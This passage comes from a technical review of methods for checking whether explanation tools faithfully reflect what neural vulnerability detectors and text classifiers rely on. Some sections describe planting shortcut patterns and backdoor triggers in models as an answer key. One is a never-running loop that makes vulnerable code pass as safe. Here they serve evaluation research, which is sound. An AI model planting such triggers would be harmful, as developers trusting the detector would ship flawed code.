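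Hase and colleagues compared these four operators and a fifth, which averages the model's predictions over many possible substitutes for the missing token. Some operators produced stranger inputs than others, but changing the training helped much more than changing the operator. To each training batch, they added a second copy of every input, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This made the models much more robust to missing tokens and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets.

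Someone still building a detector could do the same, but on code this training might push the detector towards incidental features. A copy that keeps only a random 5% of a vulnerable function will often leave out the flaw, yet it is still labelled "vulnerable". The method doesn't help someone auditing a finished detector, because it produces a different detector.

### Putting something plausible in the gap

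*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another weakness of any operator that leaves a blank. Different inputs can become identical once the highlighted tokens are gone. Suppose two functions differ only in that one calls `strcpy` and the other calls `strncpy`, which limits the number of characters it copies. The detector labels the first vulnerable and the second safe, and the explainer correctly highlights the call in each. Without the call, the two functions are identical and get the same label. Removing it therefore changes the label of only one function, and the correct explanation for the other appears to fail.

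Ge and colleagues therefore replace the highlighted features with other values and search for a replacement that flips the label. An explainer does well if replacing the features it highlights can often flip the label with only a small change. They checked the method on logistic regression, whose weights directly show each feature's true importance, and found that the method's correlation with that importance was among the highest of the metrics they compared.

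Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, adapted the idea to autoregressive language models, which are trained to predict the next token and see no mask token in training. They trained a second language model as an editor that fills gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. The test masks the 10% of tokens that the explainer ranks highest, uses the editor to fill them to fit the other label, and checks whether the tested model changes its prediction. If it doesn't, the share of masked tokens rises by 10 percentage points at a time, up to 50%. The best explainer is the one that needs the smallest share to change the prediction.

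They also measured how often each operator produces out-of-distribution text, meaning text that the tested model finds less likely than 99% of 200 original texts. The table gives these percentages for short film-review sentences and two versions of the language model Gemma-2b, each as a range over three explainers.

| Operator | Fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned, no task training |
|---|---|---|
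| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Attention switched off | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Filled by an editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

For the instruction-tuned version, almost every masked text is out-of-distribution, but most of the editor's texts are not. With this version, the three editors that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried gave similar rankings of the explainers. The rankings from the other ways of replacing tokens agreed poorly with those and with one another. For the fine-tuned version, all seven ways of replacing tokens gave similar rankings.

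Most detectors are fine-tuned classifiers, so the objection to removal tests may matter less for them than for a general-purpose model prompted to find vulnerabilities. But the measure uses the model's own likelihoods, and fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language. The figures in the middle column may therefore be low because fine-tuned models are worse at telling odd text from normal text.

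Even with natural-looking edits, Integrated Gradients can do no better than a random ranking. On the same sentences, with the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, the edits had to change 33.5% of the tokens when they were ranked by the gradient's size, 44.6% when they were ranked at random and 45.7% when they were ranked by Integrated Gradients.

Because the editor works towards the opposite label, the detector's verdict can flip because of the tokens the editor adds rather than the ones it replaces. For example, an editor that has to make an overflow look safe might insert a length check. The flip would then show that the detector responds to length checks, but not that it relied on the replaced tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. An editor for code also has to keep the program valid.

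### Erasing tokens in part

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid gaps altogether. Their soft erasure removes some entries of every token's vector, in proportion to the token's score. If token $i$ has vector $x_i$ and a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, then

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and the multiplication is entry by entry. For sufficiency, $q = a_i$, and for comprehensiveness, $q = 1 - a_i$. In a detector with 200 entries per token, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 160 of them in the sufficiency test and about 40 in the comprehensiveness test. The test doesn't require choosing $k$, and it uses the whole ranking and the distances between scores.

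To compare soft with ordinary erasure, Zhao and Aletras measured how often an explainer's scores did better than random scores for the same text under each metric. Over five explainers and four datasets, the share was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version. It was 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for the ordinary version. Soft erasure is better, but these shares are low, given that chance would yield 0.5. Ties may partly explain this, because the metrics set negative changes to zero and a tie doesn't count as a win for the explainer.

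Under soft erasure, an explainer that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and so does better on sufficiency, whether or not it ranks the words well. Huang and Chan (2026) demonstrate this flaw in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using a version that keeps or zeroes whole words and in which higher sufficiency is better. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

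Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ the score of token $i$. Take four tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.41. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.60. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps 60% of the tokens on average. Every explainer gets the same target, and Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

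After the correction, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency for both language models in the study. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight explainers on one model and two on the other. The explainers did better than random scores only at targets above 0.5, but a developer who will look at ten tokens needs them to do better at low targets. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or the explainers misorder the top words. They also concede that vectors with missing entries may still differ from anything in natural text.

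### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues instead changed the model to fit the damaged inputs. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps.

1. Compute an explainer's scores for every example in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-scoring share of each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set, and repeat this several times, because training varies from run to run.
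4. Measure accuracy on the altered test set. The further it falls, the better the explainer.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show why one might retrain the model after removing features. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the order look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left. On three image datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

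Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. This is a serious limitation for an audit. Suppose a detector relies on `strcpy`, and the variable names in the dataset also give the label away. A new detector trained without `strcpy` will learn the names and keep its accuracy, so the explainer that correctly pointed to `strcpy` scores poorly. ROAR then measures whether the dataset contains other features that can replace the missing ones.

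A retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. This could be worse on code. If an explainer highlights calls in vulnerable functions and brackets in safe ones, the pattern of masks alone reveals the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry an explanation is. Retraining takes a lot of computation too. The image study required 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each.

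### Edits that the training covered

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines token scores as faithful only for a stated family of edits, and only if two conditions hold. The first is agreement: the scores must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output and $\Delta$ the observed one, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ must not exceed a stated tolerance. The second is validity: the model's training must have covered edits of that kind. The paper rejects zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, all common reference values, because they fail the second condition.

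Suppose an explainer's score implies that masking `wmemset` will lower a detector's output by 0.8, and masking it actually lowers the output by 0.7. The two values agree within a tolerance of 0.2. But if the detector wasn't trained on masked code, the test is still not valid, because the drop of 0.7 may reflect only how this detector happens to respond to masks.

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to meet the condition. It was trained to restore masked tokens, so a mask has a learned meaning of "no information here". A detector could gain the same property if its makers masked some tokens during training, much as Hase and colleagues proposed.

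Taken strictly, the condition would probably rule out the zero-vector results on VulDeePecker, but it may be stricter than a comparison of explainers requires. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fine-tuned model gave similar rankings under every operator, including masks, so a test can violate validity and still rank explainers reasonably. The condition matters more for trusting the size of a single effect, such as the 0.7 for `wmemset`.

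### Comparing with random tokens

A random control needs no retraining and works on the detector as it is. Hooker and colleagues used random rankings as the minimum that any explainer should beat. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the comparison into a statistical test for each input:

1. Run the removal test on the highlighted tokens.
2. Draw a random set of the same number of tokens from the same snippet, and run the same test on it with the same operator.
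3. Repeat the draw until there are $M$ random sets. Basu and Chakraborty use 50 for most models.
4. Compute the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat.
5. Compute $p = (1 + b)/(M + 1)$, where $b$ is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the highlighted tokens. A small $p$ means that a random choice would rarely do so well.

In the invented snippet from earlier, removing the top three tokens lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.35. If 48 of 50 random triples lower it by less, the win rate is 96% and $p = 3/51 = 0.06$. If another detector's score also falls by 0.57, but only 30 of 50 random triples lower it by less, the win rate is 60% and $p = 21/51 = 0.41$. Comprehensiveness is 0.57 in both cases, but for the second detector, 20 of the 50 random triples lower the score at least as much as the top three tokens do.

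One snippet with 50 draws can't support a strong claim. The smallest possible $p$ is 1/51, or 0.02, and a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over snippets helps, and a bootstrap gives the confidence interval. For example, ten snippets with win rates of 96, 88, 40, 72, 100, 54, 92, 30, 80 and 68% average 72%. The bootstrap draws ten values from this list at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this several hundred times, and the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages, here about 57% to 86%. This range excludes 50%, so the explainer beats random choice on such snippets, but ten snippets are too few to show by how much.

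Removing random sets of tokens also damages the input, so comparing with them controls for the general effect of damage, but not for differences in the kind of damage. Much of a C function consists of brackets, commas and semicolons, so most random sets contain them, while an explainer may pick mainly names. Comparing highlighted names with random names, and highlighted brackets with random brackets, would be fairer.

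Hooker and colleagues also compared explainers with a stricter control, a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the model. The equivalent for code would be a rule that highlights every call to a known risky function. An explainer that can't beat this rule adds little to what a programmer could guess without the detector. Hase and colleagues used another stricter control, a random search that tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the best, using the same amount of computation as the explainers. Of the methods they tried on six text datasets, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, only a search method of their own consistently beat random search.

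### Two operators on seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty applied their test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks, with 500 examples each, covered sentiment in short film-review sentences (SST-2), sentiment in long reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI), and news topics (AG News). The two explainers were attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and the gradient.

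The test measures a form of sufficiency by keeping the top 20% of tokens and either deleting or replacing the rest. The replacement method, retrieval infill, uses tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label. The test then rescales the score so that 1 is the original score and 0 is the score of an empty input. In the paper's example, a film review scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty input scores 0.50. With the other words deleted, "gorgeous" and "seductive" score 0.72, which rescales to (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. With infill around the same two words, the rescaled score is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

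The table shows attention's win rates in per cent, with deletion first and infill second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
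| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap between deletion and infill is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention looks very faithful with deletion but worse than random with infill. The gradient scores about 83% with either operator in the same setting, so the choice of operator changes which explainer scores higher. Such gaps are rare. On the short texts the median gap is 1.7 points, and the operator moves the result across 55%, the level at which Basu and Chakraborty start counting it as positive evidence, in only five of the 28 cells. On long reviews infill usually gives the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long text damages it more than replacing the words does.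 Most functions are closer in length to a long review than to a single sentence.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explainer had win rates below 50%, so the highlighted tokens did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 involve the gradient, which often ranked an opening word such as "a" above the adjectives. This would not have been visible in the raw scores. The count overstates the problem somewhat, because nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report extend up to 5.5 points either way. GPT-2 is also a questionable model to test on, because it classified only 52% of SST-2 sentences correctly with the standard prompt.

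They also tried mask-like tokens on GPT-2, and attention's win rate fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with these tokens. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. Ties may contribute, because the win rate counts only strict wins. A model that gives every masked text the same score therefore produces no wins. Counting a tie as half a win would distinguish such a model from a misleading explanation.

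A smaller experiment used BERT, whose architecture is the closest to that of detectors such as CodeBERT. Only three of the 20 combinations of dataset and explainer had any individually significant examples after a correction for multiple tests. The experiment's design partly explains this result. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01, and with 500 examples, at least 50 must reach that minimum for any to count as significant after the correction. The reported rate could therefore be 0% even if the explainer beat every random set on as many as 49 examples.

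These are all text tasks, so the figures can't replace a measurement on code. The procedure is easier to apply to code than the infill operator is. In a film review, "gorgeous" almost always points to the same label, so a filter can exclude it from the replacement tokens. In C, whether `memcpy` is dangerous depends on the function it appears in. If the filter allows such calls, infill may add new risky code to the snippet, and if it blocks them all, the replacement text will look unlike real C.

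## Testing the explainer with repeat runs and with a known reason

A removal test evaluates one set of highlighted tokens, but LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can highlight a different set each time they run on the same snippet and detector, because they work from randomly altered copies of the code. Repeat runs show how much of an explainer's output is due to chance. If the reason for a detector's verdicts is already known, running the explainer on that detector also shows whether it can find the reason.

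### Repeat runs

To compare two runs, take the $k$ highest-scoring tokens from each, $T_i$ and $T_j$, and compute the share they have in common:

$$IS(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Warnecke and colleagues call this overlap the intersection size. If two runs of LIME share four of their top ten tokens, the intersection size is 0.4. For three runs, the result is the average over the three pairs.

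On VulDeePecker, with three runs and $k = 10$, the averages were 0.446 for LIME, 0.440 for SHAP and 0.416 for LEMNA, so on average more than half of the ten tokens change from one run to another. Two random sets of ten tokens from a 50-token input share two on average, which gives 0.2, so these scores are only about twice what chance would produce. Scores were much lower on the Android system DAMD, whose inputs can have more than 500,000 instructions. Even with $k = 50$, the best of the three methods reached only 0.040. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP scored 1.0 everywhere because they do the same calculation each time.

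Fixing the random seed would also raise LIME's score to 1.0, because LIME would draw the same altered copies every time. The explanation would still depend just as much on which copies were drawn, but repeat runs would no longer reveal it. Drawing more copies reduces this dependence but takes longer. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies per snippet for LIME and LEMNA.

A repeatable explanation can still be wrong. An explainer that always highlighted the first ten tokens would score 1.0 for repeatability on any detector. The plain gradient is also perfectly repeatable, but it did far worse than LIME in the removal test on VulDeePecker.

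Some deterministic methods give explanations that hardly depend on the model. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) discusses a group of explainers for image classifiers that change the rules for passing scores backward through the network. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers ruins its predictions, but these explainers often produce nearly the same picture as before. Zheng and colleagues argue that the changed rules make the output resemble the input image, whether the weights are trained or random. The group includes a variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, which is not the variant used on VulDeePecker. To run the same check on a detector, one can randomise its weights and compute the intersection size between the old and new highlights. A high value would suggest that the highlights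 don't depend on what the detector learned.

### Degenerate explanations

If a detector gives nearly the same output for every altered copy of a snippet, the linear model that LIME or SHAP fits has coefficients close to zero. Software will still rank the tokens and colour the top ten, but the ranking is meaningless. Warnecke and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. Ideally, about half of the copies would change class, but they found that 5% can be enough in some cases.

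In the malware system Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps reached the 5% threshold. (The paper's appendix gives 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The problem was much rarer in VulDeePecker, where 99.8% of the vulnerable snippets and 90.5% of the others reached the threshold. That leaves 7.1% of all snippets without a usable explanation, and nearly all of those contain no vulnerability. A developer will therefore rarely meet the problem when asking why the detector raised an alarm, but will meet it about one time in ten when asking why it passed a function as safe.

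Repeat runs can miss cases where the explainer has found no explanation. If every token scores zero and the software breaks ties by position, each run highlights the same ten tokens and the intersection size is 1.0. Counting how many altered copies changed class is a better check, and it takes no extra queries because the explainer has already run the detector on them. When the share is too low, the tool should report that it has no explanation. Warnecke and colleagues advise against using these methods in security work unless something else can make up for the missing explanations.

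### Planting a reason

Nobody knows which tokens an ordinary detector relies on, so there is no answer key for its explanations. One can create an answer key by training a model in which a chosen pattern decides the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers:

1. Choose a pattern of tokens that never occur in the dataset, and a rule that links it to a label.
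2. Copy some real examples, insert the pattern at random positions and set the label by the rule. Add these copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every example contains the pattern.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second on the original data.
4. Run both models on the new test set. The first should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
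5. Run the explainer on the first model and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The second model is used to rule out other clues. If it did better than chance, something else in the examples would be revealing the label, and the planted tokens would not be the only correct explanation. In the experiments, the first model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second was right 50% of the time. The planted pattern lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points.

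Bastings and colleagues used three patterns. In the simplest, a single token sets the label. In the second, that token sets the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens are always present and their order sets the label. For the two-token patterns, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the token did not determine the label by itself. They scored each explainer by precision, the share of its top one or two tokens that belong to the pattern.

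The table gives the precision on long film reviews for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. BERT is a transformer, like CodeBERT, and the LSTM is the same kind of network as VulDeePecker.

| Explainer | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 |
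| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small gaps mean little, but the large ones are informative. With the L2 norm, the plain gradient is the best explainer for BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one token of a pair. With the mean, it fails on both models. The norm was more consistent than the mean in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, and here it is also far more accurate, at least for finding a shortcut.

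Integrated Gradients would score 1.0 on repeat runs with either baseline, but its precision for a single token on BERT is 0.59 with one baseline and 0.99 with the other. Repeat runs therefore don't test the settings that the user has to choose. LIME's precision also depends on the number of altered copies. On BERT's ordered pairs, it rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

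Preprocessing can erase a pattern planted in code. VulDeePecker drops comments and renames variables, so a special comment or variable name would never reach the network. The pattern also has to survive when the input is cut to a fixed number of tokens, and it should not change how the program behaves, since that might add or remove a real vulnerability.

### Why success may not carry over

Failure on this test is more informative than success. If an explainer misses the one token that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it on the same kind of detector when the reasons are less obvious. Success shows only that the explainer can find this kind of pattern in this model. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input gave a precision of 1.00 for single tokens in all three datasets, but 0.35 for a token in context in the long reviews, so testing only single tokens would have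 made the method look more reliable than it was.

A planted pattern is also unusually easy to find because it predicts the label perfectly and no other token does. An ordinary detector probably combines many weak clues, such as a risky call, a missing check and a few habits of the programmers in the dataset. Several of these clues may overlap, so removing one would hardly change the score.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence of a more basic difference, between features that work on their own and features that depend on the rest of the input. They studied backdoors, which are planted patterns that make a model output a label of the attacker's choice, in four versions of an image classifier. They turned the explanation of each image into a new input and measured how closely the model's decision matched its decision on the full image. The explanation alone was enough to reproduce the decision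 when the backdoor was a fixed patch or a patch that moves around the image. It was not enough for a pattern tailored to each image or a slight warping of the whole image, because those depend on the rest of the picture. Ordinary images divided into the same two types. Most backdoor tests of explainers use variants of the fixed patch, so they cover only features that work without context.

The experiment did not involve code, but a buffer overflow seems to belong to the second type, because whether `memmove` is dangerous depends on two sizes that may appear several lines away. The closest text pattern is the token in context, which is also the pattern the explainers failed on most often in the long reviews.

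### Random dominance

He et al. (2023) developed their tests because ordinary removal tests gave a strange result. In one text example, removing the top 20% of words according to the gradient lowered the score by 72.33%. Removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients, which were quite different, lowered it by 72.39%. Removing a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%. They use the term "random dominance" for cases like this, where removing random features lowers the score more than removing the features the explainer chose.

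Whether explainers beat random feature removal depended on the data. On handwritten digits, removing a random tenth of the features lowered the score by about 1%, compared with 58% for Integrated Gradients. On small colour photographs, random removal lowered it by 65%, while the best of ten explainers lowered it by 53%. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar inputs. A separate detector flagged 10% of the original photographs as out-of-distribution, and 64% of those with features removed.

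Random choice also outperformed explainers on VulDeePecker, though by less. As described earlier, He and colleagues found that in the security tasks, random removal often turns a dangerous input into a normal one, but not the reverse. The older ranking of explainers on VulDeePecker did not include a random choice for comparison, and SHAP and the plain gradient did so badly in it that they may have been no better than chance.

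He et al. conclude that the removal test is at fault, since a random selection can't be a good explanation, but a random selection would also win if the test were sound and the explainers were bad. On photographs, random pixels might also win because they are scattered over the whole image, so removing them does more damage than removing a cluster of the same size. Telling these three possibilities apart requires a test that removes nothing.

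### The three trend tests

Each trend test changes the model or the input in small steps, so that the model's behaviour follows a known course, and then measures whether the explanation follows the same course. The measure is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they move in opposite directions. With $P$ as the model's series and $S$ as the explainer's,

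$$\rho(P,S) = \frac{\text{cov}(P,S)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_S}$$

The evolving-model-with-backdoor test plants a pattern, called the trigger, in a model that is already trained:

1. Continue the training with some examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. Save a copy of the model at regular intervals.
2. Put the trigger into a test input and record the probability that each saved model gives the attacker's label. This probability should rise as the training goes on.
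3. Run the explainer on the same input with each saved model, and record what share of the trigger lies among the top 10% of features.
4. Correlate the two series.

In an example with an image classifier, the gradient reached 0.979 and LIME 0.607.

The partial-trigger test keeps the finished backdoored model and changes the input:

1. Insert 10% of the trigger into a clean input, then 20%, and so on up to the whole trigger.
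2. Record the probability of the attacker's label at each step.
3. Record how much of the trigger the explainer highlights at each step.
4. Correlate the two series.

In the example, the gradient scored −0.880 on this test and Integrated Gradients scored 0.948. So the same explainer can do very well on one trend test and fail another.

The evolving-model test does without a trigger:

1. Train an ordinary model and save copies along the way.
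2. Record how much the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, changes from each copy to the next. The changes should shrink as the model settles.
3. Explain one input with every copy, and record the share of highlighted features that changes between neighbouring copies. This is 1 minus the intersection size.
4. Correlate the two series of changes.

This last test overlaps with repeat runs because it also penalises noise. If more than half of an explainer's top tokens change by chance, they will keep changing after the model has settled, and the correlation will be low. But the test doesn't check whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones. An explainer that highlighted the least important tokens could pass if its choice settled along with the model.

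### Ten explainers and the VulDeePecker task

The comparison covers the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and six others. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those gradients, VarGrad takes their variance, and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared applies the squared version to Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the input with its response to a reference input. Occlusion blanks out one small window at a time and records the change in the output.

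For the vulnerability task, He and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM on 39,753 code segments from the VulDeePecker data, 10,440 of them vulnerable. The backdoor's trigger is a block of code with a loop that never runs, so it does not affect the program's behavior. The backdoor was apparently meant to make vulnerable code with this block pass as safe. Segments with the trigger made up 1% of the data, and the backdoor worked on 98.54% of them.

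The table shows the highest averages over the three tests, for this task and four others.

| Task | Explainers with the highest averages |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared 0.86, Integrated Gradients 0.82, Occlusion 0.75 |
| Small photographs | Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared 0.71, Occlusion 0.71, Integrated Gradients 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Integrated Gradients 0.82, SmoothGrad 0.75, VarGrad 0.72 |
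| PDF malware | Gradient 0.66, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared 0.63 |
| Vulnerable code | Integrated Gradients 0.45, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared 0.30 |

Integrated Gradients comes first on code with a correlation of 0.45, but He and colleagues class anything between 0.3 and 0.5 as small. The runner-up barely reaches that range. The 0.45 is also lower than every average listed for the other four tasks.

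The design gives further reasons for caution. The average combines results from two rather different detectors. Two of the three tests use the backdoored detector, which takes 100 tokens and is right 95.87% of the time on clean code, while the third uses the clean detector, which takes 50 tokens and is right 91.90% of the time. Each of the tests that follow training also has only about five saved models. For a single series of five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. And because the loss fluctuated on this dataset, He and colleagues discarded saved models that did not fit the expected decline. They argue that this removes noise, but it also makes the known trend partly a product of selection.

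Code with a partial trigger may be as unfamiliar to the detector as code with tokens removed, which is the problem the trend tests were meant to avoid. Training included only complete triggers, and a tenth of a loop is a fragment such as `while (`. The triggers are also of the simplest kind, with a constant position, size and pattern, which He and colleagues recommend because backdoor defences can more easily reconstruct such a trigger from the model. Zheng and colleagues don't discuss the trend tests, but their objection to context-free backdoors applies to the two trend tests that use a trigger.

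Still, Integrated Gradients does well on VulDeePecker in both the removal test and the trend tests. Because the two kinds of test have little in common, this is better evidence than either result alone. The results for LIME differ: it tied for first place in the removal test, but in the trend tests sampling methods like LIME generally did worse on code than gradient-based ones. LIME's poor repeatability may explain some of this difference. The two studies also used different implementations of LIME and different detectors.

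He and colleagues support their ranking with a snippet that the detector correctly flags with 95% probability. Integrated Gradients highlights the copying function `wcscpy` and two placeholders for a variable and a number, while SHAP highlights a type name and a closing bracket. They consider only the first explanation useful to the reader. But they are judging plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the detector had overfitted to brackets, SHAP's explanation would be the faithful one.

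Their other check is more convincing, although it uses images. They trained a classifier only on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. It reached 90.10% on the backgrounds alone and 58.45% on the objects alone, so it relied mainly on the background. This is closer to a real artefact than a backdoor is, because the backgrounds are ordinary scenery and the model learned them without any relabelled examples. For this model, the trend tests ranked Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared above plain Integrated Gradients. Its explanations had a similarity of 0.81 to a mask of the background, compared with 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. The trend tests had therefore ranked the explainer that exposed the artefact higher, although a different explainer came first on code.

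## Comparing highlighted tokens with the vulnerable lines

When researchers plant a pattern, they know which tokens a faithful explanation should highlight, but they don't know this for an ordinary detector. Many papers on detectors use the dataset's labels instead and count how many highlighted tokens fall on lines known to be vulnerable. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out using such labels to test faithfulness. The count is still informative alongside a removal test, but researchers can't tell from the count alone whether the explainer or the detector is bad.

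### What line coverage depends on

Cheng and colleagues measure the overlap as line coverage. If $s^e$ is the set of highlighted tokens and $s^v$ the set of tokens on the labelled lines, then

$$LC = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}$$

They compute it once for triggering lines and once for fixing lines. For detectors that work on graphs, both sets contain nodes instead of tokens. The SARD program mentioned earlier shows how this works. Comments replace the lines that fill the two buffers:

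```
3  data = new char[50];
   // 4-5: memset writes 49 letters to data, then the string ends
6  char dest[100];
   // 7-8: memset writes 99 letters to dest, then the string ends
9  memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest)*sizeof(char));
```

Line 9 copies 99 characters out of a buffer that holds 50, so it is the triggering line. The standard repair enlarges `data` to 100, which changes lines 3 to 5. Line 9 has 17 tokens, and lines 3 to 5 have 28. Suppose an explainer's top seven tokens include three from line 9 and two from lines 3 to 5. Triggering coverage is then 3/17, or 18%, and fixing coverage is 2/28, or 7%.

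Both figures need to be compared with the highest possible coverage and with the coverage expected from picking tokens at random. Seven tokens can cover at most 41% of the tokens in line 9 and 25% of those in lines 3 to 5. An explainer that picks $k$ of a snippet's $N$ tokens at random covers $k/N$ of the labelled tokens on average, regardless of how many tokens are labelled. For seven tokens out of 50, that is 14%.

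High coverage requires an explainer that finds the tokens the detector uses, a detector that uses the vulnerable lines, and labels that mark those lines correctly. Suppose a detector has learned that functions with two calls to `memset` are usually vulnerable. This pattern is an artefact, a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but is unrelated to the flaw. A faithful explainer highlights the two `memset` tokens and nothing on line 9. A program that highlights every call to a copying function, without running the detector, covers part of line 9 and scores higher.

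Even an ideal detector may use lines that don't match the labels. The flaw depends on the 100 in line 6, but that line is labeled neither triggering nor fixing, so a detector that compares the two sizes gets no credit for using it. Line 9 is the same in the repaired program, so on its own it can't distinguish the two versions. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect detectors to depend more on fixing lines than on triggering lines.

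Combining coverage with a removal test narrows down the explanation:

| Fall in score on removal | Coverage | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger than for random tokens | High | The detector uses the labelled lines and the explainer found them |
| Much larger than for random tokens | Low | The detector relies on other code, either an artefact or relevant code without a label |
| Similar to random tokens | High | The highlights look right, but nothing shows that the detector uses them |
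| Similar to random tokens | Low | The explainer failed, or no small set of tokens drives the verdict |

### Seven detectors and ten explainers

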